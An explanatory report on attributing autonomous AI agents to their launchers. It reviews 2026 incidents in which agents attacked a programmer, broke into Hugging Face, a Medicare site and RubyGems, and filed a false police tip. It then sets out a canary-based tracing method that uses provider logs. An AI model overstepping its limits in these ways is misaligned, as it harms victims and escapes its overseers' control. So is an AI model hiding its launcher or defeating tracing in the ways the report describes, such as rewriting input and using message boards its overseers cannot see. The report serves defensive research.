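# Tracing autonomous AI agents back to the people who deployed them

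## What tracing an agent to its launcher means

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model plans and acts through tools such as a browser, a command line or a payment account. Tracing an agent means linking something it did, such as a message, a payment or a break-in, to the account behind it, and then to the person or organisation that started the agent. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) call this problem agent attribution and believe they are the first to define it as a separate security problem.

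Tracing is important for agents that someone releases deliberately. People often assume these agents are easier to contain than ones that escape by accident, because accounts, payments, identity schemes and the law all lead back to someone. How true this is depends first on what an agent needs to run and who keeps records of it.

### What an agent needs to keep running

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines agents as compound software systems that contain one or more AI models, operate in an environment and take actions within it. The compound structure matters for tracing because the model and the ordinary code around it often run on different companies' computers. The model only turns text into more text, while the code supplies its input, reads its output and carries out the commands.

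An agent needs a model, a computer, money, and accounts on whatever services it uses. The model usually comes from a model provider, a company that runs the model on its own machines and sells access through accounts. An agent can instead use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without a provider account. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the capability, so an agent that uses one loses some ability but far from all of it. The computer usually belongs to a host, a company or network that rents out machines.

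Money ties these together. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, study agents that might pay their own way, and they break the running costs into parts. An agent can fund itself over a given period when

expected revenue ≥ model calls + outside tools + cloud computing + transaction fees + failed attempts.

Until an agent reaches that point, somebody has to pay its bills, and each payment may leave a record. The bills can be small enough for a private person to afford. Qu and colleagues cite one model whose maker reports an operating cost of about a dollar an hour in some configurations, or roughly $720 for a month of continuous running.

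### Who holds which record

In an invented case, Dana rents a small server, installs a free agent framework and buys credit with a model provider. She gives the agent a payment account, an email address and a profile on a site where programmers share code. She tells it to earn money by fixing bugs for a fee, then stops reading its messages. Three weeks later, the agent begins to threaten a programmer who refused to pay. He wants the threats to stop and wants to know who is behind them.

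Several parties hold a piece of the answer:

| Party | What it typically holds | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The text going into and out of the model, with times, session and Dana's account | What the agent did with the output |
| Host | Dana's customer account, how she paid, when the server ran | The purpose of the work, and often its content |
| Payment firm | Payer, payee, amount and date, perhaps a verified name | What the agent did with the things it bought |
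| Code-sharing site | The agent's profile, sign-up email, posts and network address | Which model wrote the posts, and for whom |
| The programmer | The threats | Nearly everything else |

Chocron and colleagues call the split between the two ends of this table an observability gap. The people on the receiving end see the behaviour but not the account. The provider has the account in its logs but no efficient way to tell which of its many simultaneous sessions produced the threats. Chocron and colleagues note that agents use the same networks and accounts as people do and leave much the same traces, and that investigators with legal powers can already work through a single case by combining records from several firms. This is difficult to do for many incidents because each one needs its own investigation across several organisations.

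Dana's case is also simple because one person set up everything. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a harder case, in which one agent hands a task to a second, which picks a third-party add-on that calls an outside service. The log records the second agent's call but not the agent that began the task. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines a user as whoever issues the initial request, so a "user" can itself be an AI. This report therefore uses "launcher" to mean the person or organisation that started an agent, whether or not they still control it.

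*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) argues that an agent must be traceable to a human or a corporation because agents are not legal entities and existing institutions need one to deal with. A trusted party can keep that link confidential. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) divides tracing into two links, one from the action to the agent and one from the agent to a person or organisation that can answer in law. A legal proceeding then joins the two. Either link can fail on its own. The programmer might prove that Dana's agent sent the threats and still not find Dana. Or he might find a verified person who turns out to be a straw man, someone who lent or sold an identity and had nothing to do with the agent.

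### Release, escape and copies

A deliberate release means starting an agent with the intention that it run without supervision, whatever the motive. Dana did this, even though she did not want anyone threatened. An agent escapes when it acts outside the limits its launcher meant to set. A deliberately released agent can also escape, as Dana's would have if she had told it never to contact anyone who turned it down. A copy is another running instance of an agent, started by the agent itself or by another copy.

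Chocron and colleagues instead mainly distinguish operators who want the harm from operators who do not. This distinction is useful for tracing because a launcher who means no harm has less reason to disguise the agent's traffic, while a malicious one may rewrite or filter all of it. But it leaves out what is particular about Dana's case, that nobody was watching. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, made a similar observation about the incidents of 2026 in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. He said that some agents had found a way out and testers had connected others to the internet, by mistake or by choice, but that the common failure was the lack of monitoring.

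Research on loss of control, where people can no longer reliably steer an AI system, often leaves out deliberate release. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) covers only cases that no human intended. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, classify loss of control under malfunctions, separately from malicious use. An agent that someone launches to run alone, and that works as designed, does not fit either category very well.

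The Singapore Consensus warns that people could lose control of AI if someone deliberately releases highly agentic systems. It cites two early signs, Conway, a project for agents that pay for their own computers, and Moltbook, a social media site for agents, but judges current capabilities insufficient for a full loss of control. The digital edition, *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), adds that people know little about what agents now do on the web. It calls for research on monitoring those who supply agents with computing power, on agent IDs, and on where to intervene, and acknowledges that adversaries can get around most methods of monitoring.

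### Why people release agents on purpose

Profit is the most obvious motive for giving up control of an agent. Qu and colleagues argue that independence can be profitable because an agent that relies on no single platform keeps earning when platforms suspend accounts, limit access or change their rules. They describe two arrangements that keep money flowing to the launcher. In one, every copy of the agent pays into a shared wallet. In the other, each copy keeps its own wallet and passes on part of any surplus above a set level, as a kind of tax. Qu and colleagues expect these arrangements to appear before fully independent copies do, because they reward the launcher. The arrangements also help investigators, who can follow the money to the person who receives it.

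Other launchers act out of curiosity. The anonymous person behind MJ Rathbun, an agent that published an attack on the programmer Scott Shambaugh after he rejected its code, described the project as a social experiment, according to The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. Qu and colleagues compare such projects to the early days of Bitcoin and the World Wide Web, which their makers also released as experiments. An experimenter may take no income from the agent, which leaves no revenue to trace back to them.

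Some people believe that agents should be independent. Sigil, the creator of Conway's open-source Automaton, complains that people have built minds that can think for themselves without letting them act for themselves. Sigil presents the software as a "sovereign" agent that improves and replicates itself, with "No human operator required." In this design, an agent that cannot pay stops existing. According to the same page, Sigil is buying more servers for an expanding Conway Cloud, so there may be a commercial motive as well as a belief in independent agents.

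In his 2023 essay *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio gave an early account of how people might launch dangerous AI out of extreme ideology or malice. He defines a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity. He argues that brains are biological machines, so engineers can in principle build a machine with human-level learning. Such a machine would outdo humans, because computers can copy themselves, pool what the copies learn and read far faster than people. In his view, nothing guarantees that its goals would include human well-being. Once the method is known, somebody could therefore build a dangerous one, and the quickest route is for a person with the skills and the means to do it deliberately.

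Bengio then lists reasons someone might do this: anger, often over injustice; hatred fed by racism, conspiracy theories or religious cults; sociopathy; and psychotic episodes. He argues that the damage such people do is currently limited because they are fairly rare and individuals lack the means to cause a catastrophe. A public recipe that runs on affordable hardware would give them the means, leaving only their rarity to limit the damage. He contrasts this with nuclear weapons, which require huge amounts of capital and expertise.

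The essay concerns superintelligent systems and doesn't estimate how many people would want to release one. Its argument about access applies to any harmful agent that becomes easy to start, superintelligent or not, and people who intend smaller harms will have the means sooner. Bengio proposes to prevent a release through a ban on giving powerful systems autonomy, international treaties, better education and mental health care, and less inequality, rather than relying on catching the culprit afterwards.

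### The claim, and what it requires

The claim to test is that a deliberately released agent is easier to contain because someone is responsible for it. This claim has a real basis. Qu and colleagues note that when the launcher supplies the server, accounts and money, ending the agent is trivial because the launcher can stop the process or withdraw the passwords. Martin similarly argues that humans create agents and give them their tasks, "and so people have to take responsibility for that."

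The comparison with escapes is less favourable than it first looks. An escaped agent has a launcher too. If that launcher is a company with a public name, full logs and a reputation to protect, it will probably want the agent stopped as much as anyone does. Someone who released an agent on purpose may have hidden their name and may want it to go on running. So the existence of a responsible person cannot be what makes the difference, since there is one in both cases. For the claim to hold against an unwilling launcher, four conditions have to hold together:

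- Investigators can identify the launcher, which means the actual person and not a borrowed identity.
- The law can reach that person. A name in a country that will not cooperate may be worth little.
- The launcher can still stop the agent. Someone who gave away the passwords, or whose agent has started copies on machines they have never heard of, may be unable to obey a court order.
- All this happens in time, before the agent has done most of its harm or spread beyond the launcher's control.

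Some of these are unnecessary when the launcher cooperates. Shambaugh asked the person behind MJ Rathbun to shut the agent down, and its account on the code-sharing site GitHub went inactive, although The Shamblog never published a name and no court took part. The launcher only needed to still control the agent and be willing to stop it. That willingness came late, since by Shambaugh's account the agent ran for six days after the attack appeared.

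Delay also makes the other conditions harder to meet. Every firm that has to search its records adds delay, and an agent that can start copies may use that time to grow beyond its launcher's control. Qu and colleagues set the threshold at the point where new copies come online faster than defenders shut them down.

### Naming, cutting off and proving

An investigator can use a trail to name a person, cut off a resource, or supply evidence. These uses have different requirements, but people who call an agent "traceable" tend not to distinguish them.

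Naming requires tracing the whole path from the action to the agent, to an account, to a human being. Evidence also requires records of that path that will stand up in court, kept by somebody who can vouch for them. He and colleagues argue that for legally consequential harms, only this kind of accountability has legal force. They point out that one can watch an anonymous agent in perfect detail and still have no defendant. Some of them work for the Chinese state bodies behind the identity system their paper presents, so they have a stake in the conclusion, but their point about lawsuits is hard to dispute. However, it only addresses remedies, and the programmer whom Dana's agent is threatening wants the messages to stop today, well before he could get a remedy.

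Cutting off means ending an agent's access to a model, a server or money, whether or not anyone knows who launched it. This requires tracing much less of the path than identifying the launcher does. Suppose Dana opened her provider account with a stolen identity. The provider can't identify her, but once it has matched the threats to a session, it can still suspend her account, and the agent loses its model. The host can likewise suspend the server. Qu and colleagues observe that shutting down the machine can disable an agent that still depends on it, however much money the agent holds.

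Cutting off the resource works only if someone other than the launcher controls it. If Dana ran an open-weight model on a computer in her flat, no model provider or host could switch it off, and naming her might be the only way to get at the machine. Chocron and colleagues exclude such agents from the scope of their tracing method. A suspended launcher can also come back under another name, so the resource may have to be cut off repeatedly.

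Stopping an agent quickly can also damage the record of what it did. When Shambaugh asked for MJ Rathbun to be shut down, he separately asked GitHub not to delete the agent's account, to preserve a public record of the episode.

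## How agents were traced in 2026, and how long it took

Five cases from 2026 left enough dated evidence to follow each step of tracing the agent. In the MJ Rathbun case, a private person had released the agent on purpose. In the other four, AI companies were training or testing agents that did things the companies had not intended.

### MJ Rathbun

In February 2026, the agent MJ Rathbun published its attack on Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the Python plotting library Matplotlib. Shambaugh could see the code the agent submitted, its comments on GitHub and its blog posts, but not who paid for the agent or which company's model had written the attack.

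Shambaugh asked his readers for ways to analyse the agent's behaviour, and one of them, Robert Lehmann, showed him how to collect its GitHub activity in a spreadsheet. According to The Shamblog, the agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. The attack appeared eight hours into this 59-hour stretch. A person would have had to sleep, so Shambaugh took the pattern as good evidence that the agent was acting on its own. He also sorted the activity by time of day, which can reveal a human author's time zone. This didn't work, because the agent spent much of its time responding to other people, so the chart probably showed when American users were awake.

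Since none of this pointed to a person, Shambaugh asked whoever ran the agent to come forward, anonymously if they liked. To weed out impostors, he asked the operator to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts, which would prove that they controlled the account without revealing their name.

The launcher came forward six days after the attack, in a post on the agent's own blog. Before the agent did anything, the launcher had set it up on OpenClaw, a framework for running agents, inside a virtual machine and with its own accounts, to keep the launcher's personal data from leaking. The launcher had also switched between several models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

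The accounts still existed, though. One of those providers ran the model that wrote the attack, and that provider would normally have a customer record for the session.

Shambaugh noticed that the confession contained spelling mistakes and curly apostrophes, while the agent's own posts used straight ones, which suggested that a person had typed it in a word processor. He had no activity logs beyond GitHub to check the confession against. He put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the attack without direction, 20% that the launcher ordered or approved it, and 5% that a human had been pretending to be an AI all along. The Shamblog reports that he also found clues that narrowed down the launcher's location and demographic, but kept them to himself because he did not want to start a witch hunt.

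The person who launched the agent never explained why it kept running for those six days. They knew at least part of what had happened, because the agent had messaged them about the criticism it was getting. They say they replied only that it "should act more professional". Shambaugh guesses that they were too interested in the experiment to end it.

### Hugging Face

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, dates the attack to 9 to 13 July. OpenAI writes in its technical report that the agents first reached the public internet in this episode on 8 July and compromised Hugging Face's production systems from 11 to 13 July.

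Hugging Face could see far more than Shambaugh could. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes a log of more than 17,000 recorded events. The company used its own AI agents to turn that log into a timeline in hours instead of the usual days. It knew which credentials the intruder had touched and recognised that the intruder was a system of AI agents. But it didn't know whose agents they were, or whether they ran on a model behind a provider's account or on an open-weight model. The commands came from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes and passed through public services, so there was no obvious sender to contact. Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement.

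OpenAI had the rest of the evidence but did not realise it. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems, but staff did not at first connect it to the break-in.

The agents were linked to the break-in on 20 July, after OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored in an account at another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, which said it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the same Organization 1 account and the hostname of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

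Once the two companies were sharing information, tracing the agents took less than a day. The delay came earlier, because OpenAI took time to notice that it had relevant information. The 19 July alert concerned the agents' actions against OpenAI's own systems, which played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, so finding the link depended partly on luck. The hostname might have led Hugging Face to OpenAI anyway, but it had not done so by the 16 July disclosure.

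OpenAI had also missed earlier chances. On 27 June, an alert led its responders to agents that were using an internal software server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the same server failed, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the server offline and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, a day before the agents reached the internet. The company now accepts that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response.

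After the match, OpenAI took steps that no outsider could have taken. It blocked the test from running and reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work on that family of models, though it found and stopped one more version on 29 July. On 25 July, it ended all training and use of the model mainly responsible. These steps may well have prevented further incidents, but they did not limit the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended a week before anyone knew who was behind it.

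### Two government websites

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It read non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. Unlike Hugging Face, which knew that something had happened, the Australian government did not notice. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also look into why government systems had not detected the intrusion.

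OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, during a wider review of its agents' activity. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files* reports that OpenAI began this review partly because of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI notified Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, on 10 September. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* adds that OpenAI emailed the notice to a public mailbox that researchers normally use to report security flaws. Services Australia told the country's signals intelligence agency on 15 September, and Albanese told the press in New York on 23 September.

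The email came 84 days after the breach, which OpenAI took 54 days to notice. The remaining 30 days had little to do with tracing, because OpenAI already knew whose agent it was and whose website it had entered.

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on the Philadelphia police department's website for unsolved murders. It wrote that it had seen someone matching the description near the scene. The tip went to spam and never reached an investigator. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages.

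Anthropic found the false tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The police searched their tip records only after that, and found the message, which they had held for 81 days. The department called the delay unacceptable, while Anthropic said that this and the other incidents in its report had minimal real-world impact. The harm was slight because nobody had acted on the tip. To the police, the tip was spam with nothing to suggest an AI company, and they would have had no reason to look at it again if Anthropic had not contacted them.

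Whether a false tip from a model breaks the law is a separate question. CNA's *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police website* notes that Pennsylvania's offence of false reporting covers "a person" who knowingly makes a false report.

### RubyGems

The attack on RubyGems, a service where Ruby programmers share packages of code, is the only one of the five that outsiders traced before the launcher said anything. On 11 May, new accounts began appearing every two or three minutes and uploading junk. RubyGems closed sign-ups on 12 May and reopened them on 16 May.

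Security firms named the episode GemStuffer and treated it as an attack on the software supply chain. Its purpose puzzled them because the packages were mostly fetching pages that British local councils had already published. Infobae's *Todos buscaron al hacker durante cuatro meses* (2026) reports that the security firm Socket suggested it was either a trial run of a worm or an automated scraper that used RubyGems for storage. One of Socket's analysts, Joseph Edwards, suspected an AI because of the speed and the names. But Infobae writes that nobody suspected an AI laboratory for four months.

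*OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026) traced the attack to OpenAI using only the public packages and conversations with the services affected. It did not use OpenAI's training logs, which would have settled where the attack came from. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names, fifteen gave "oai" as their author, and one listed a contact address beginning with "openai". A program that detects AI-written text rated a sample of the packages as entirely machine-written.

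By itself, this is weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone can type "oai" into a package name, and someone who wanted to blame OpenAI would do so. Kitts and colleagues acknowledge that the text detector can show that an AI wrote the packages but not whose AI it was.

The better evidence came from comparing the packages with another incident. A week earlier, Von Arx, Slade Byrd, Kitts and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, had described about 18,000 posts that agents calling themselves OpenAI's had left on a nearly abandoned German wiki. The RubyGems agents had accessed 49 of the same files as the wiki agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*, and 1,397 packages mentioned a page-fetching service that the wiki agents had used heavily. This overlap would be much harder to fake than a name, because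 a forger in May would have had to know what the wiki agents were reading. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, finds the similarity to the wiki case the most convincing part of the argument, since OpenAI had by then confirmed that the wiki agents were its own.

OpenAI also confirmed the RubyGems case, on 11 September, the day the researchers published. It said its agents had used the platform to reach the internet for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information. The confirmation came 123 days after the flood began and 129 days after the first package that Kitts and colleagues attribute to the agents.

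People in the RubyGems community told the researchers that OpenAI had never informed them of the attack. Willison sees two possible explanations. Either OpenAI still could not find the attack in its own logs, even after the Hugging Face and wiki incidents, or it knew and chose not to tell RubyGems. The public evidence doesn't show which is right.

The wiki incident gives some reason to take the second possibility seriously. Von Arx and colleagues found that the first visits to the wiki from network addresses related to OpenAI came on 21 June, and that the agents abruptly stopped editing the next day, apart from a brief return in early July. They conclude that OpenAI had probably discovered the message board and intervened. The public did not learn of this until the researchers published on 4 September. Eastern Eye's *What happens when AI agents learn to hide from humans?* cites a Reuters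 report that OpenAI officials had known for weeks, and also reports the company's denial that its lawyers had discouraged staff from investigating.

RubyGems defended itself without tracing the agents. It closed sign-ups on 12 May, reported that the spam had stopped on 13 May, and removed more than 500 packages. This worked for a while, but the agents uploaded five more packages on 26 and 27 May and another 83 on 18 June.

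### How long each case took

Each count of days in this table runs from when the activity began (for MJ Rathbun, when the attack appeared) to when the victim learned who was responsible.

| Case | Activity began | Someone made the link | Victim learned who | Days | Public learned who |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MJ Rathbun | February 2026 | The launcher knew throughout | Launcher came forward without a name | 6 | Never |
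| Hugging Face | 9 July | 20 July | 20 July | 11 | 21 July |
| Medicare statistics site | 18 June | 11 August | 10 September | 84 | 23 September |
| Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 81 | 9 October |
| RubyGems | 11 May, with a first package on 5 May | By 11 September | By 11 September | About 123 | 11 September |

Tracing came too late to prevent the main harm in all five cases. The Medicare breach and the false tip were over long before anyone found them, the attack on Hugging Face lasted about five days, and the worst of the flood at RubyGems lasted about two. MJ Rathbun's attack was online within eight hours of its session starting. An investigation that takes even a week is too slow to stop incidents like these, but it could still help against an agent that stays active for months.

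The launcher also supplied the confirmation every time, and no victim in this group identified a launcher by name against the launcher's will. MJ Rathbun's launcher posted on the agent's blog, OpenAI matched its stolen credentials with Hugging Face's, and OpenAI and Anthropic reported their own agents to the Australian government and the Philadelphia police. Outsiders investigated the RubyGems case, but their evidence consisted of resemblances until OpenAI confirmed the link.

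### A laboratory compared with someone who hides

If launchers have to confirm their own role, the claim that deliberately released agents are easier to contain is weaker. The laboratories were publicly known and had money and reasons to cooperate. Albanese could complain directly to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a coalition of 15 states that demanded answers about the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI hired outside investigators and shut down a research model. Shambaugh, by contrast, could only publish an appeal and wait for a response.

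A laboratory does not expect its agent to escape, so it has no reason to disguise the agent in advance. Engadget's *OpenAI agents hacked a software service before the Hugging Face incident* notes that the RubyGems agents made no attempt to hide, and they scattered what looked like their developer's initials across hundreds of packages. MJ Rathbun's launcher, by contrast, had set up separate accounts and used several providers from the start. Those steps required no great skill, but they were apparently enough to keep the launcher's name from becoming public even after the story had spread widely.

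If a private individual had deliberately used an agent to break into Hugging Face, the company would still have had its log, a list of stolen credentials, the account at Organization 1 and a server's hostname. But nobody would have contacted it on 20 July with a matching list. Hugging Face or the police would have had to follow those leads one company at a time, in search of someone who had prepared for such a search.

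People who hide make mistakes. The person who launched MJ Rathbun made several, if Shambaugh's clues about location and demographic are sound, and the written confession gave Shambaugh more text to examine. A determined investigator with legal powers might well have found a name. However, this person had not planned the attack, by their own account, and chose to come forward. Someone who expects the police to look for them would probably be more careful and would have no need to confess.

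Agents can also make mistakes, as the RubyGems agents did, and these could expose even a careful launcher. An agent that runs unsupervised for weeks has many chances to reveal any information it can access. A launcher can guard against this by keeping personal data off the agent's machine, as MJ Rathbun's launcher tried to do.

A person who deliberately launches an agent also leaves evidence of intent, because they have to configure it, pay for it and tell it what to do. In MJ Rathbun's case, this evidence included a "soul" document, which defined the agent's personality and contained the line "Don't stand down", and instructions such as "you respond, dont ask me". Such material could show that the person who launched an agent had chosen not to supervise it. An escape leaves no comparable record of a person deciding that it should happen.

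But the launcher holds most of this evidence. Shambaugh saw the document only because the launcher published it, and he could not rule out that they had made it up. He also could not tell whether the launcher had written its combative lines or the agent had added them itself, as its default settings allowed. Proof of intent is valuable once investigators have a suspect and can seize a computer or demand records, but it is much less useful for finding the suspect.

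The laboratories were slow. OpenAI took 54 days to notice the Medicare breach, and Anthropic took 72 to notice the false tip. Counting only days, the anonymous hobbyist did best of the five. A launcher being well known does little for a victim who doesn't know whom to ask. RubyGems could have written to OpenAI in May, but it had no reason to pick OpenAI over anyone else. Identifiable launchers don't always cooperate either. OpenAI didn't send its email until a month after it discovered the Medicare breach.

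This narrows the gap between release and escape but doesn't close it. The laboratories' delays arose because they didn't look or didn't tell anyone, and a company can shorten both kinds of delay by monitoring its agents and reporting what it finds. OpenAI's agents reached the public internet on 8 July, and within two weeks the company had found and announced its own role in the break-in. More diligence by the launcher doesn't help when the launcher is hiding, because the launcher already knows who is responsible and isn't saying. In the MJ Rathbun case, the launcher decided to speak after six days, so the case doesn't show how long an unwilling launcher could have stayed hidden.

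Five cases are also far too few to estimate how often tracing succeeds, and they are not a fair sample because they include only incidents that someone discovered. Laboratories keep searchable records of what their agents do, so their incidents are more likely to be discovered. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes one such search. Willison, writing after the RubyGems report, asked how many more incidents had yet to be found.

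The gap is probably worse for deliberate releases, since a private launcher has no duty to search old logs and publish the results. The one example here is known to be deliberate largely because its launcher said so. If the launcher of a more careful agent never comes forward, its victims may see only a flood of spam or a break-in by unknown people. The security industry classified the RubyGems attack that way for four months, even though the package names contained the developer's initials.

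## Model accounts and provider logs

An agent that runs on a hosted model has to send the provider almost everything it works on. At each step, the agent's code sends the model the web page, message or command output it has just received, and the model returns the next action. The provider can therefore record what the agent received and which actions the model returned, and link every entry to an account. Hosting companies and payment firms don't normally see the agent's plan, so the model account is the strongest lead to whoever launched such an agent.

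Chocron and colleagues base their tracing method on this log. The launcher may control everything else, including the server, the tools and the instructions, but the call must reach the provider. The same applies to an open-weight model if the launcher rents access to it from a company such as OpenRouter or Fireworks AI. Even serious attackers have accepted this exposure to use a capable model without running their own hardware. Chocron and colleagues cite a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on roughly thirty targets, and a lone operator who used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into several Mexican government bodies.

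The difficulty is still the observability gap between the victim, who sees the agent's actions, and the provider, which sees sessions. Watermarks don't close it. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider builds into its model's text, and at best it proves which model wrote a threat, not which of the model's many customers was using it. Chocron and colleagues conclude that the signal has to travel from the victim into the agent, and from there into the provider's log.

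### How long the log lasts

For customers who build on its models, OpenAI keeps prompts and responses for up to 30 days by default, or longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI needs them to protect someone from harm. Google may keep logs of the use of its frontier models for up to 30 days. Anthropic set the same period for its most capable models on 9 June 2026, including for business customers who had previously been exempt. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. Anthropic keeps the text of a chat for up to two years if its automated classifiers flag it as a violation.

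Thirty days is short compared with the 81 to 123 days that victims waited for an answer in three of the five 2026 cases. If those agents had belonged to ordinary customers and no classifier had flagged them, the provider might well have deleted the text before anyone asked for it.

OpenAI doesn't keep prompts or responses for customers it has approved for "zero data retention", so there is no text to search. It still has their account details, billing information and usage figures, along with a separate record of administrative events, such as changes to users and access keys. Because the exemption requires approval, someone like Dana can't simply switch the log off. OpenAI can also withdraw a customer's exemption to investigate a severe risk.

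Providers are now giving up their ability to read large customers' logs. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that in November 2026 Anthropic began to let businesses store the 30-day record on their own cloud services, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans the stored text for signs of sophisticated attacks. If it finds any, Anthropic receives an alert but can't read the text that triggered it. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* promised eligible customers zero retention on two of the models until this system was ready. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which OpenAI learns the type of suspicious activity but not its content.

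Software of this kind could in principle search for a planted signal, but the customer would hold the transcript needed to confirm a match. A customer whose access key was stolen would probably hand over the transcript, but one that launched the agent itself might not.

### Inject, request, search, return

Chocron and colleagues propose to connect the two sides with a canary, a recognisable signal placed in content that the agent will read. An authority does this on the victim's behalf. It could be a police unit, a platform's abuse team or another accountable body whose requests the provider can authenticate. In Dana's case, the abuse team of the code-sharing site could do it in four steps:

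1. **Inject.** The team replies to the agent's latest threat and includes an invented ticket number. The agent reads the reply, and its code passes the text to the model.
2. **Request.** The team notes when the agent read the reply. It sends the ticket number to each participating provider, with a narrow time window that allows for queues and inaccurate clocks.
3. **Search.** Each provider checks the sessions that were active in that window. The search runs inside the provider, so the team doesn't see other customers' text.
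4. **Return.** The provider gets a ranked list of matching sessions and their accounts. It can warn, slow down or suspend an account itself, or pass the candidates to the authority for investigation.

This requires no help from the launcher and no advance registration of agents, but the authority must put the canary where the agent will read it. That is easy if the agent answers messages. If the agent chooses its own targets, the authority has to predict where it will go next, perhaps to another employee of the same company or another machine on the same network. A canary in the wrong place doesn't help trace the agent, but it doesn't implicate anyone either.

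Once an attack has ended, it is too late to plant a canary. But for Chocron and colleagues, any text that the agent read can also serve as a canary if it is long enough and unique within the time window. A victim with good records could therefore send a provider an unusual file name and the minute when the intruder opened the file. This would work only while the provider still had the log.

Researchers had already used planted text to help recognise agents. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024) describes a decoy server that used hidden instructions and response times to distinguish AI agents from other attackers. In about three months, it recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts and 8 potential AI agents. This method could suggest that an attacker was an AI, but it could not identify whose account the AI was using.

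### Lexical and semantic canaries

The invented ticket number is a lexical canary, a distinctive sequence of characters or words that the provider finds by exact matching. One random canary is enough, because no other session is likely to contain it. In tests by Chocron and colleagues without input filtering, the search found every code they had inserted into a conversation or a server's response. Codes on web pages sometimes disappeared when ordinary software summarised or stripped down the page before the model saw it.

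Someone who deploys an agent and expects canaries can have software rewrite everything before it reaches the provider, which would destroy an exact code. Chocron and colleagues therefore designed semantic canaries, which are recognised by their meaning, style, function or structure. Examples are a caller's anger or the purpose of a web page. The provider looks for these properties with a classifier, a program trained to recognise them, and can often find them even after the wording has changed.

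One such property identifies nobody, because plenty of callers are angry. The authority therefore starts with a list of *n* possible properties, secretly picks *k* of them at random and works all *k* into what the agent reads. The provider reports a session if it finds at least *m* of the *k*. If P(x) is the set of listed properties that the classifier finds in session x, and K is the secret selection, the session matches when

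|P(x) ∩ K| ≥ m.

A higher *m* produces fewer false matches but also misses more of the sessions that the authority marked.

The list must be long, so that there are many possible selections. Its properties must be about equally common, so that a launcher can't concentrate on a few rare ones. They must also look ordinary in context, and the agent must need them for its task. Chocron and colleagues had a language model propose candidate properties, estimated how common each one was from 500 ordinary items, and discarded the rarest and most common.

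The list doesn't have to be secret, because a launcher who knows it, along with *k* and *m*, still doesn't know which properties the authority picked. To be certain of avoiding a match, the launcher would have to remove *n* − *m* + 1 of the list's *n* properties, which is 28 out of 30 in the conversation test when three must match. Removing a fixed half of the list would defeat a five-canary search with the same threshold exactly half the time. These calculations assume that removal always succeeds and leave out the damage to the agent's work, so they can't replace an experiment.

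### Results in conversation, web and cyber tests

Chocron and colleagues ran their experiments on their own data, not on a provider's live logs. For conversations, they had a small open-weight model write 200,000 twelve-turn dialogues about everyday requests for help. They used 30 writing patterns as canaries. A model rewrote one user message for each selected pattern, and a detector checked the model's internal activity for the patterns.

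For the web test, the researchers took 10,000 real pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and added properties such as the kind of site a page appeared to belong to. In the cyber test, an agent attempted fifteen purpose-built hacking exercises, with up to 20 turns for each, and read pages to which the researchers had added similar properties.

The recovery rate is the share of marked sessions that the search finds. The false-match rate is the share of unmarked sessions that it returns. All results in this table use five canaries.

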